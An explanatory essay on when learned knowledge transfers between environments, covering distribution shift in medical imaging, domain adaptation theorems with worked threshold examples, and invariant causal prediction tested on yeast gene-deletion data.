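# What must stay the same in an environment for learned knowledge to transfer

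## What it means for learned knowledge to transfer

Machine learning systems, like people, learn in one set of circumstances and use what they learn in another. A model trained on a company's orders from last year has to forecast next year's, and a robot that practised in a simulator has to walk on a real floor. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and the philosophy of science study when such knowledge carries over, under names such as transfer learning, domain adaptation and external validity. Most conclude that knowledge carries over if some part of the world stays the same, but they disagree about which part.

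In a well-documented failure of transfer, a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two institutions did worse on patients from a third. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH). They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from the Indiana University network.

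Much of the lost accuracy had come from recognising the hospital rather than reading the lungs. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so telling the two hospitals apart was enough to score well. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. When tested within a single hospital, where this cue couldn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is about what it achieved at home without the cue, although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The network's limited ability to read lungs therefore seems to have transferred tolerably well,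 but the association between hospital and disease did not.

Newer and larger models have reduced the problem without removing it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compares twelve pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, with older convolutional networks. The foundation models coped better with new data, but mid-sized ones did as well as the largest. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten such models all strongly encode which medical centre an image came from, and that when they misclassify an image, they tend to confuse it with images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 models in which none was fully robust, and correcting for both stain colour and batch effects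 did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. The size of the drop varies widely. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports worse results at outside sites in all six of its studies. In one, specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients, while in another, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%.

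An environment is whatever produces the learner's data and, if the learner acts, responds to its actions. The source is the environment that supplies the training data, and the target is the one in which the learned model is used. Transfer means performing better in a new environment because of what was learned in an earlier one. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version, in which knowledge from a source task lowers the error on a target task even though the data distribution or the task differs. The comparison is with a learner that lacks the earlier experience, so a model can do worse in the target than in the source and still have transferred something. By this standard the X-ray network did transfer to Indiana, although it would have been a mistake to expect 0.931 there.

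### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the input, here an image, and y for the label, here pneumonia or its absence. An environment has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each image together with each label. Any joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y∣x) = P(y) P(x∣y)

P(y∣x) is the probability of a label given an input, and P(x∣y) is the probability of an input given a label. A change of environment may alter one of these probabilities but not the other.

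| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) | The clinic sees older patients, but a given image means what it meant before |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | Pneumonia becomes more common, but looks the same on film |
| Concept shift | P(y∣x) | Nothing in particular | Another hospital applies the word "pneumonia" more readily to the same image |

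Papers use the terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" inconsistently. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) uses "covariate shift" only if P(y∣x) is the same in source and target, and "label shift" only if P(x∣y) is. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) defines each shift only by an inequality between distributions, so any difference in P(x) counts as covariate shift, whatever else differs. Only the stricter definitions specify which conditional distribution stays the same, and therefore what a learner can reuse in the target.

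A label shift usually brings a concept shift. Suppose that a certain shadow appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and in 10% of images without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, Bayes' rule puts the probability of pneumonia given the shadow at (0.8 × 0.342) / (0.8 × 0.342 + 0.1 × 0.658), or 81%. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the same calculation gives 9%. A doctor who moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH and kept using the 81% figure would greatly overestimate the probability of pneumonia. She could calculate the correct probability at either hospital from the 80% and 10% figures and the local pneumonia rate.

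In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue that the direction of causation helps determine which factor will stay the same. They call the process that turns a cause into its effect the mechanism, and assume that it carries no information about how often the cause occurs. A change in one then gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Where the input causes the label, P(y∣x) is the mechanism and should survive a change in P(x). Their example is the splicing of genetic sequences, whose basic machinery may be stable across species although the genomes differ. Where the label causes the input, as when a disease causes a shadow or the intention to write a 7 causes marks on paper, P(x∣y) is the mechanism, and P(y∣x) changes whenever P(y) does. The assumption that the mechanism carries no information about the cause is plausible for natural processes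 but is not a theorem, and Schölkopf and colleagues apply it only to cases without unmeasured common causes.

Often, however, an unmeasured variable, called a hidden confounder, influences both the inputs x and the outcome y. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which households receive food stamps, where eligibility rules differ between American states and no survey records everything that matters. If the confounder's distribution changes between states, P(x), P(y), P(x∣y) and P(y∣x) can all change at once. The joint distribution of x and y given the confounder may still stay the same, but a learner without data on the confounder cannot use it directly.

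Besides an unchanged P(y∣x), proofs about covariate shift require coverage, a condition the table does not show. Coverage means that the situations met in the target also occur, with positive probability, in the source. Comparing P(y∣x) between source and target makes sense only for an x that occurs in both. Tasche assumes that whatever has probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target, and concedes that this is rather strong. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that where the target contains inputs the source never produces, the source's label probabilities for those inputs can take any value without contradicting the source distribution. The average difference between the two labelling rules then has no definite value, and no sample can estimate it. Chen and Xia instead use entropic optimal transport to pair source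 inputs with mostly nearby target inputs, and compare labels within the pairs. The resulting quantity is well defined, but it counts an unchanged rule as shifted if the rule's labels differ between neighbours.

### Stationarity, invariance and manipulability

"Staying the same" can mean at least three things, and discussions of transfer often fail to distinguish them. Stationarity means that the probabilities governing the data do not change over time. Invariance means that a particular relation stays the same across a stated set of environments while other things change. Manipulability means that if someone changes the cause in a relation from outside, the effect changes as the relation predicts.

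The relation between the metal token in the X-rays and pneumonia can be stationary without being invariant across hospitals or causal. If Mount Sinai and NIH keep their tokens and their mix of patients for years, the token remains a reliable predictor of pneumonia risk in their pooled images. But it doesn't help predict pneumonia in Indiana, and changing the token wouldn't change whether a patient has the disease.

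The relation between barometer readings and storms can be invariant even though the data are not stationary and the barometer does not cause storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the usual version of this example, in which falling air pressure both moves the dial and brings the storm, while the dial has no influence on the weather. If a stormy winter follows a calm summer, low readings become more frequent, so the data are not stationary. But with an accurate instrument, the chance of a storm at a given reading may well be the same in both seasons. If an experimenter instead sets the dial with a randomising device, the correlation between dial and storm disappears.

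How she sets the dial matters, because if she first looks at the air pressure and moves the dial to match, storms will still follow low readings even though the dial doesn't cause them. The same entry describes an inactive drug whose recipients recover faster because being treated has a placebo effect. An intervention here therefore means a change that sets or alters one mechanism and leaves the others as they were, so that any effect has to come through the variable in question. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea.

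A relation can be manipulable without being stationary or invariant. On a dry road, pressing a car's accelerator raises the speed by a roughly predictable amount, so the driver can use the pedal to control the speed. On ice, the same pressure spins the wheels. The relation between pedal and speed is therefore not invariant across road surfaces, and it is not stationary over a winter in which the roads sometimes freeze.

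Full stationarity implies that every relation in the data will hold tomorrow as it held today. It implies nothing about other places or about what happens once somebody acts, because acting changes the environment. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with the human birth rate. A statistician can use stork numbers to predict births, but the correlation is no grounds for advising a government to breed storks to raise the birth rate.

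### Why some assumption is unavoidable

David Hume held that all reasoning from the observed to the unobserved assumes that nature is uniform. Logic cannot establish this principle, because a world whose regularities stop tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because inferring that nature will stay uniform from the fact that it has been so far already assumes the principle. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sets out this two-step argument and discusses a reply by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober accepts that every induction needs some assumption, but says it does not follow that they all need the same one. A doctor who generalises from last winter's patients relies on facts about pneumonia and needs no principle about nature as a whole. Sober stresses that this replaces the circularity with a regress,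 because the facts about pneumonia rest on further inductions with their own assumptions.

Machine learning has a mathematical counterpart in the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labelling rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. If both labels are 1, two rules fit, one with a 1 for C and one with a 0, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels, so every learner is right under exactly four of the eight rules. For example, a learner that repeats B's label is right under 000, 011, 100 and 111 (in the order A, B, C), and one that reverses B's label is right under the other four. The theorem extends this result to any finite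 number of inputs and to partly random labels. Averaged uniformly over all labelling rules, every learner is wrong on unseen inputs half the time. This holds for right-or-wrong scoring but not necessarily for other measures of error.

The theorem does not establish that all learning methods are equally good in practice, because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible rules. Averaging uniformly treats C's label as a coin toss whatever the labels of A and B, which assumes from the start that there is nothing to learn. Wolpert knew this, and held that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert must instead justify the uniform average, and that he gives no good reason for it. They keep a weaker claim, that any algorithm that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the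 example, if B and C are known always to share a label, four rules remain, and the learner that repeats B's label is right under all of them. If B and C always differ, the perverse learner does better.

Researchers disagree about how general the added knowledge can be. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends a learner that prefers simple explanations and assumes only that its environment has some unspecified structure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it implausible that working methods depend on such a general belief about the world. Many standard algorithms take a model as an input alongside the data, and the model expresses an assumption suited to the problem. These problem-specific assumptions seem more useful for transfer. A preference for simplicity would not have protected the X-ray network, because the hospital cue was simple and, in the source data, correct.

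In a new environment, A and B may also have new labels, a difficulty that the three-input example leaves out. Tasche concludes that a learner given the target's inputs but none of its labels cannot meaningfully predict those labels without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

### Four questions about a case of transfer

If the assumption has to be local, the evidence for it has to come from the particular case. Most of that evidence comes from asking what changed between source and target, what stayed fixed, which parts of the change the learner could observe, and whether anyone could intervene.

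Several things changed at once in the X-ray study. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while Indiana's all came from outpatients. The rate of pneumonia differed, and so did the threshold for recording it, since the Mount Sinai labels counted a case as positive even when a radiologist only raised the possibility. The appearance of a diseased lung presumably stayed the same, though Zech and colleagues could not isolate every factor that distinguished the hospitals. The network was trained without any Indiana images, so it had no information about the change. Unlabelled images from Indiana might not have been enough to identify it either, because, as Tasche notes, the target's inputs alone do not determine the shift when a label shift and a covariate shift occur together.

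Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data by assembling cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varying how the cases were split between the two institutions. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those institutions and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from those institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The gap between the training institutions and Indiana was significant in all four cohorts with unequal rates but not in the balanced one. This is much better evidence that the network used the hospital cue than the original comparison of 0.931 with 0.815. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training institutions, because the intervals around the two Indiana scores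 are wide and overlap.

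## When an unchanging rule cannot be transferred, shown with points on a line

The X-ray study cannot show whether an unchanged relation between image and disease would have been enough for transfer, because several other things changed along with the hospital. A mathematical example can keep the relation the same by construction. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses such examples to prove that the covariate shift assumption, that P(y∣x) stays fixed, does not guarantee transfer, even when the source and target inputs lie arbitrarily close together.

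The learner has labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target, and must produce a classifier for the target. For example, someone might train a spam filter on one person's sorted mail and install it on another person's mailbox. In this setting, a condition counts as sufficient for transfer if, whenever the condition holds, some learner can get within a chosen margin of the best available classifier with a chosen probability. The amount of data needed may depend on the margin and the probability, but not on the particular source and target.

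In the examples, inputs are points between 0 and 1 and the available classifiers are thresholds. A threshold at t gives label 1 to every point below t and label 0 to all others.

### Distance and joint error

The distance d between source and target depends only on the unlabelled inputs. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between them, so d compares the shares of source and target inputs that fall in each interval. It equals twice the largest difference between these shares over all intervals. It ranges from 0 to 2, and a learner can estimate it from unlabelled samples.

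The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any available classifier achieves. A small λ means that a single classifier has low error on both the source and the target. Estimating λ requires labels from both, and this learner has none from the target.

### Odd and even points

Example 6 in the paper uses twelve points with a spacing of ξ = 2/23. The target inputs are the even multiples of ξ from 0 to 10ξ, all equally likely and all with label 1. The source inputs are the odd multiples from ξ to 11ξ, also equally likely, all with label 0. Covariate shift holds because the same rule assigns the labels in both environments: even multiples get 1 and odd multiples get 0.

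Since the points alternate, an interval can contain at most one more point of one kind than of the other. The shares of source and target points that fall in it therefore differ by at most 1/6, which makes d = 1/3. A threshold at 0 classifies every source point correctly and every target point incorrectly. Moving it slightly to the right corrects the error on the target point at 0 but on none of the others. A threshold at 1 classifies every target point correctly and every source point incorrectly. The two errors sum to at least 5/6 for every threshold, so λ = 5/6. (Ben-David and colleagues give the rougher values d = ξ and λ = 1 − ξ, which have the same limits.) With 1,000 points of each kind, d falls to 0.002 and λ rises to 0.999. Source and target inputs are then almost indistinguishable by any threshold, but the best source classifier still fails on the target.

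A richer set of classifiers would not help. It would let the learner represent an alternating rule, but every source label is 0, so the learner would have no evidence for one.

No point in the example occurs in both environments, so the source lacks coverage of the target. Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving every missing point a tiny probability would restore coverage but would not change the result, because a sample of ordinary size would almost never contain those points. They also point out that in realistic problems the possible inputs far outnumber the sample, so the same input rarely appears in both samples and almost any set of labels is consistent with an unchanged rule.

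### Reweighting the source data

A common remedy is to give source examples more weight where target inputs are frequent, so that the source sample resembles the target, and then train on the weighted sample. Examples 7 and 8 test this method. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. (These numbers set the paper's ε to 0.1.) The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Their labels are all 1 in Example 7, matching the source labels in that range, and all 0 in Example 8.

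| Classifier | Source error | Target error in Example 7 | Target error in Example 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.7, the best on the source | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold at 1, the result of reweighting | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

No threshold fits the whole source, and the one with the lowest source error gets only the last tenth wrong. In Example 7, the whole target lies in that tenth. Reweighting ignores the source points below 0.9, and since the remaining points are all labeled 1, the threshold moves to 1. This turns complete failure on the target into complete success in Example 7 and does the reverse in Example 8. In each example, some single threshold does fairly well on both environments, with λ at 0.2 in Example 7 and 0.1 in Example 8. But the learner sees the same data in both examples, so it cannot tell whether to reweight.

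Example 8 breaks covariate shift by flipping the labels between 0.9 and 1, so one could fairly object that reweighting was never meant for such cases. Ben-David and colleagues answer this objection with a proof that combines the examples. Between 0.9 and 1, the source contains only odd points, all labeled 1, and the target contains only even points. One candidate rule labels the even points 1, and another labels them 0. Both agree with every source label, so whichever is true, the same rule holds in source and target.

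### Why no learner can do better

Theorem 1 states that covariate shift and a small λ are not sufficient together. However small λ is required to be, there are a source and a target on which every learner can fail, with any amount of data. For each learner, some labelling rule satisfies both conditions but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Theorem 2 states the same for covariate shift and a small d, and its proof uses the odd and even points of Example 6. Theorem 2 applies to any set of classifiers whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for thresholds.

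Both proofs use two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. Any label it gives a target point is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its target errors under the two rules add up to 1. For any samples it receives, at least one of these errors is therefore 1/2 or more. So one of the rules must give an error of 1/2 or more in at least half of all sample draws, and the proof uses that rule. The argument is similar to that of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it needs only two rules instead of an average over all possible rules.

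### The assumptions that do suffice

A small d and a small λ are sufficient together, as earlier work had already shown. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out the bound for any available classifier h, leaving aside a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that attains λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most d/2 more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the target is therefore at most its error on the source, plus d/2, plus the errors of h* on the source and the target, which sum to λ.

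In Example 6, a threshold at 0 has a source error of 0, so the bound is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals its error on the target. In Example 8, the threshold at 0.7 transfers perfectly, but its bound is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.1, which rules out no possible error because an error rate can't exceed 1. So a large bound means that successful transfer isn't guaranteed, but it may still happen.

Covariate shift doesn't appear in the bound. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that it cannot replace either of the other assumptions and is redundant when both hold. But this conclusion depends on how distance is measured. The survey also gives a bound in which an unchanged rule removes the term for differences between labels. That bound measures distance over every possible set of inputs, not just intervals, so the odd and even points are as far apart as possible. Nobody can estimate this distance from finite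 samples for arbitrary distributions. The first bound avoids that distance but includes λ, which a learner cannot measure without target labels.

### Why matching the representations is not enough

The bound inspired a popular way of training neural networks. If d is large, a network can transform the inputs into an internal representation in which source and target are similar. One part of the network is trained to tell the two environments apart, while another learns features that prevent this but still predict the source labels. This training lowers the source error and d, and researchers hope that λ stays small.

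*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can go wrong with points on a line. The source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that assigns 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both, so λ = 0 for the original inputs. A transformation then adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, so that both sets lie evenly between 0 and 1 and their distributions match perfectly. But the source point −0.25, with label 1, and the target point 1.75, with label 0, both move to 0.75. Source and target labels disagree like this across the whole interval, so every classifier's source and target errors now add up to 1, and a network that learns the source perfectly is wrong about the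 whole target.

Subtracting each target input from 2 would have worked instead. This also spreads the target inputs evenly between 0 and 1, but it reverses their order, so the labels agree with those of the source. Both transformations match the inputs equally well and allow a perfect source classifier, so the learner would need target labels or some prior knowledge of the problem to know which to use.

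Matching also fails when the labels differ in frequency. If the representations have the same distribution in two hospitals, a classifier that uses them must report pneumonia equally often in both. If the true rates are 34.2% and 1.2%, as in the X-ray study, its error rates in the two hospitals add up to at least 33 percentage points, however good the network is. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit that also covers imperfect matching, but it gives only about 8 points for these rates, and they note that it is not the tightest possible. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such methods are unsound in principle when label frequencies differ.

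In experiments with three collections of digit images, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on the target rose within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The digits occur with different frequencies in the three collections, so the decline fits the theory. The collections also differ in style, so the similar results from additional experiments on artificially unbalanced data are important support for the theory.

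### What further knowledge adds, and what it costs

Coverage becomes useful once there is a limit on how rare the target's inputs can be in the source. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) defines a weight ratio C, the smallest ratio of any input's source probability to its target probability. If the rule is unchanged, a classifier errs on the same inputs in both environments. These inputs are at most 1/C times as common in the target as in the source, so the classifier's target error is at most its source error divided by C. For example, if every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, a source error of 2% means a target error of at most 4%.

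This guarantee is weak when the source error cannot come close to zero. In Example 7, C is 0.1 and the best threshold has a source error of 0.1, so the bound allows a target error of 1, which is the actual error. Unlabelled target data help here because every threshold misclassifies some region, and the learner can tell which region matters only from the target data. A learner whose classifiers could represent the 0s between 0.7 and 0.9 would not need the target data.

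Even with good coverage, a learner can need enormous samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, prove that without strong prior knowledge of the source task, the required data grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In their hard case, a random half of all inputs has label 0 and the other half has label 1. The source draws from all inputs and the target from only one of these halves, so C = 1/2. The learner knows that all target labels are the same, but not whether they are 0 or 1. A single target input that also appears in the labelled source sample would reveal which, but such overlap becomes likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of possible inputs. For inputs made of 40 yes-or-no answers, a learner that wants at most 10% error with 90% probability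 needs at least 812,000 examples. For 80 answers, it needs about 850 billion. Most of these can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the number of labelled source examples can stay at its usual level.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, object that this case would be hard even without a shift, because a learner can learn random labels only by seeing the inputs one by one. They prove that if a learner can efficiently learn a class of rules in a single environment, it can also do so under covariate shift with a bounded weight ratio. If C = 0.1, it must reach a source error of 0.5% to guarantee 5% on the target, which takes only polynomially more data. This limits the practical reach of Ben-David and Urner's result but doesn't contradict it, because Pagnoni and colleagues assume a class of rules that fits the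 source, whereas the learner in the hard case knows only what fits the target.

Smoothness is the assumption that nearby inputs usually have the same label, so labels change mainly in regions with few inputs. A learner can then give each target input the label of the nearest source example, and coverage has to hold only for regions, not single points. Ben-David gives a guarantee for this method, but the part of the error bound that depends on data shrinks slowly when inputs have many dimensions. Halving that part takes 4 times as many labelled source examples on a line and 2,048 times as many in ten dimensions. Smoothness is false in Example 6, where the method would mislabel every target point.

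A few target labels can help more than any of these assumptions. In the interleaved example, a single label shows which candidate rule is true. In general, a learner can minimise a weighted sum of its errors on the labelled source and target samples. The survey derives the best weights from an upper bound on the target error. By this calculation, source data become useless once the number of target labels reaches the VC dimension divided by A², where A is roughly d/2 + λ. For thresholds, that is 25 labels if A is 0.2 and 400 if A is 0.05. These figures are rough because they come from an upper bound on the error.

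Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, question the focus on worst cases, which may be rare. They assume that source, target and rule come from a known probability distribution, and they measure a learner's average error. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label given the data. In the interleaved example, the data never change the odds between the two candidate rules, so the best average error depends only on the probabilities assumed at the start. It is 1/2 if the rules are equally probable and 1% if one of them has a probability of 99%. They prove more generally that the uncertainty about target labels that remains after seeing the data sets a lower limit on every learner's error.

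A preference for simple rules is one way to set such odds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have a bias that suits it. The paper measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all possible sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Goldblum and colleagues observe that real data nearly always do have a much shorter program. If so, a learner that prefers simple rules will be right far more often than an average over all rules suggests.

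In the interleaved example, this learner would extend label 1 to the even points between 0.9 and 1, as most people probably would. In Example 6, it would choose the simplest rule that fits the source, which is that every label is 0, and would get every target point wrong. The true rule in Example 6 is also very simple, since the labels alternate. So even when the true rule is simple, the simplest rule that fits the source may not hold in the target.

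## Predicting the effects of gene deletions in yeast from invariant relations

The impossibility proofs of Ben-David and colleagues apply to a learner with labels from only one environment. A learner with labelled data from several environments can check which relations stayed the same across them and rely on those in a new one. Yeast geneticists have data of this kind. When a gene is active, the cell makes messenger RNA from it, and the amount of this RNA is the gene's expression level. Genes regulate one another, so deleting one often changes the expression of others. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and each deletion strain has to be made and measured in the laboratory. Researchers would therefore like to predict the effects of an untried deletion from data on normal yeast and existing deletion strains.

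Kemmeren and colleagues (2014) published such data in *Large-scale genetic perturbations reveal regulatory networks and an abundance of gene-specific repressors*. The version that later studies used covers 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene.

Correlations in these data are not enough to predict what a deletion will do. If the expression levels of genes A and B rise and fall together, A may regulate B, B may regulate A, or a third gene may regulate both. Deleting A changes B only in the first case. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a way to tell these cases apart by comparing environments.

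### How invariant causal prediction works

Intervening on variables other than an outcome Y does not change the probability of each value of Y given all its direct causes. Invariant causal prediction reverses this reasoning and searches for sets of inputs with this property. For every set, including the empty one, it fits a linear regression of Y on the inputs in that set and tests whether the slopes and the error variance are equal in all environments. It rejects the set if they differ by more than chance would explain. It then selects only the inputs that belong to every remaining set.

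For example, suppose Y has one cause, X1, and one effect, X2. Let Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, where both noise variables have variance 1. The variance of X1 is 1 in one environment and 4 in another.

| Inputs | Slopes when X1 has variance 1 | Slopes when X1 has variance 4 | Error variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Accepted |
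| X2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 and 5/6 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Accepted |

The slope of Y on X2, which is their covariance divided by the variance of X2, is 2/3 in one environment and 5/6 in the other. The slope on X1 is 1 in both, so the method accepts the set containing only X1. It also accepts the set containing both inputs, because Y produces X2 in the same way in both environments. X1 is the only input that appears in both accepted sets, so the method correctly selects X1 alone.

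Using both inputs halves the error variance, so a forecaster might prefer to keep X2. This works as long as the variance of the noise in X2 stays about the same. If it rises above 3, the average of X1 and X2 predicts Y less accurately than X1 alone. At 4, for example, the average has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for X1 alone. X2 is useless to somebody who plans to intervene, because changing it from outside has no effect on Y. Somebody who read the slope of 2/3 as a causal effect would wrongly expect Y to rise by 2 when they raised X2 by 3.

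If the researcher tests each set of inputs at an error rate of, say, 5%, then with at least 95% probability every input the method selects is a direct cause of Y, however many sets she tests. This follows because the set of true causes has at most a 5% chance of being rejected. If it is accepted, it contains every input common to all accepted sets, and the method selects only those inputs. The researcher does not need to know what changed between the environments, as long as it was not the mechanism that sets Y.

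Because the method is so cautious, it often selects only some of the causes, or nothing at all. Peters and colleagues compared it with six other methods in 100 simulated settings. Its rate of false selections stayed within the chosen limit of 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for another method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

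### Six of eight predictions confirmed

For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues treated normal yeast as one environment and all the deletion strains together as another. They divided the strains into three groups and predicted the effects of the deletions in each group using data from normal yeast and the other two groups. When they looked for causes of a gene's expression, they left out the strain that lacked that gene, because deleting it was an intervention on the outcome itself. They could not test every subset of the 6,169 inputs, so they first used a regression method to pick ten candidates for each gene and then tested sets of up to three. They kept a result only if it contained a single cause.

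A prediction that A affects B counted as correct if, in the strain without A, the expression of B was in the highest or lowest 1% of its distribution in normal yeast. The deletion also had to change the measured level of A by as much. About 9.2% of gene pairs meet both criteria, so a random guess has that chance of being correct. Of the method's eight predictions that could be checked against the data, six were correct. Eight random guesses would include 0.7 correct ones on average, and would include five or more less than once in a thousand attempts. Four other methods, two of them based on simple correlation, each got one or two of their eight highest-ranked predictions right, which is no better than chance.

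Eight predictions are few, and the success rate depends on how good a fit the method requires. Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set of inputs fitted well, because a poor fit suggests a curved relation or a hidden confounder. When they relaxed this requirement, the method made 21 predictions, and nine were correct. Only three of the 13 additional predictions were correct, though this is still more than twice the rate of random guessing.

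Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, applied a much stricter criterion to the same data. They counted an effect only if the levels of both the deleted gene and the affected gene lay outside the range of all other samples and strains, which holds for about 0.1% of the 9.1 million possible pairs. They ran the method on many random subsamples and ranked its predictions by how often it selected them. The top four predictions were all correct, as were seven of the top 20, whereas random guessing would get at most 0.03 of 20 right on average. Existing biological knowledge would have helped little, because a database of recorded gene interactions contained only 327 of the 10,679 pairs with a strong effect.

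This second test also requires transfer without coverage. In a confirmed case, the deleted gene's expression level is by definition outside the range of the training data, so the relation between the two genes had to hold, at least roughly, beyond the range in which the method found it. But the test checks only whether the second gene's expression changed markedly, so it gives no evidence that the linear model predicts the size of the change.

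Some of the predictions may also have succeeded because deleting a gene can damage the DNA that controls its neighbour. This would change the neighbour's expression even if the deleted gene does not regulate it. The systematic names of yeast genes record their positions on the chromosome, and in three of the first four pairs, including the top pair, YMR104C and YMR103C, the two genes are neighbours or two places apart. Such predictions would still hold for deletions in the laboratory, but they might not hold for a drug that blocks the first gene's product and leaves the DNA intact.

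Neither test shows that a predicted cause acts directly, since a deletion can work through intermediate genes. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* proves that a simpler procedure does not in general recover the direct causes either. That procedure draws an arrow from one variable to another wherever intervening on the first changed the second, then removes arrows that a longer path could explain. Predicting the outcome of a deletion, however, requires only its total effect.

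### What happens when the conditions fail

The guarantee requires that no environment changes the mechanism that sets Y. Suppose the variance of Y's own noise in the small example rises from 1 to 4 while X1 keeps a variance of 1. The slope of Y on X1 is still 1, but the error variance has changed, so the test rejects X1. It also rejects the other sets, so the method selects nothing. The result is worse if X2 is an exact copy of Y. The relation Y = X2 then holds in both environments while the relation to X1 does not, so the method selects X2 as a cause of Y when it is actually an effect.

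Researchers who suspect that some interventions act directly on the outcome can compare environments two at a time, so that at least some comparisons avoid the problem. Meinshausen and colleagues did this with measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells under eight experimental conditions. They found 15 causal links. Earlier studies had reported 12 of them, and the other three were the reverse of known links, which may indicate feedback.

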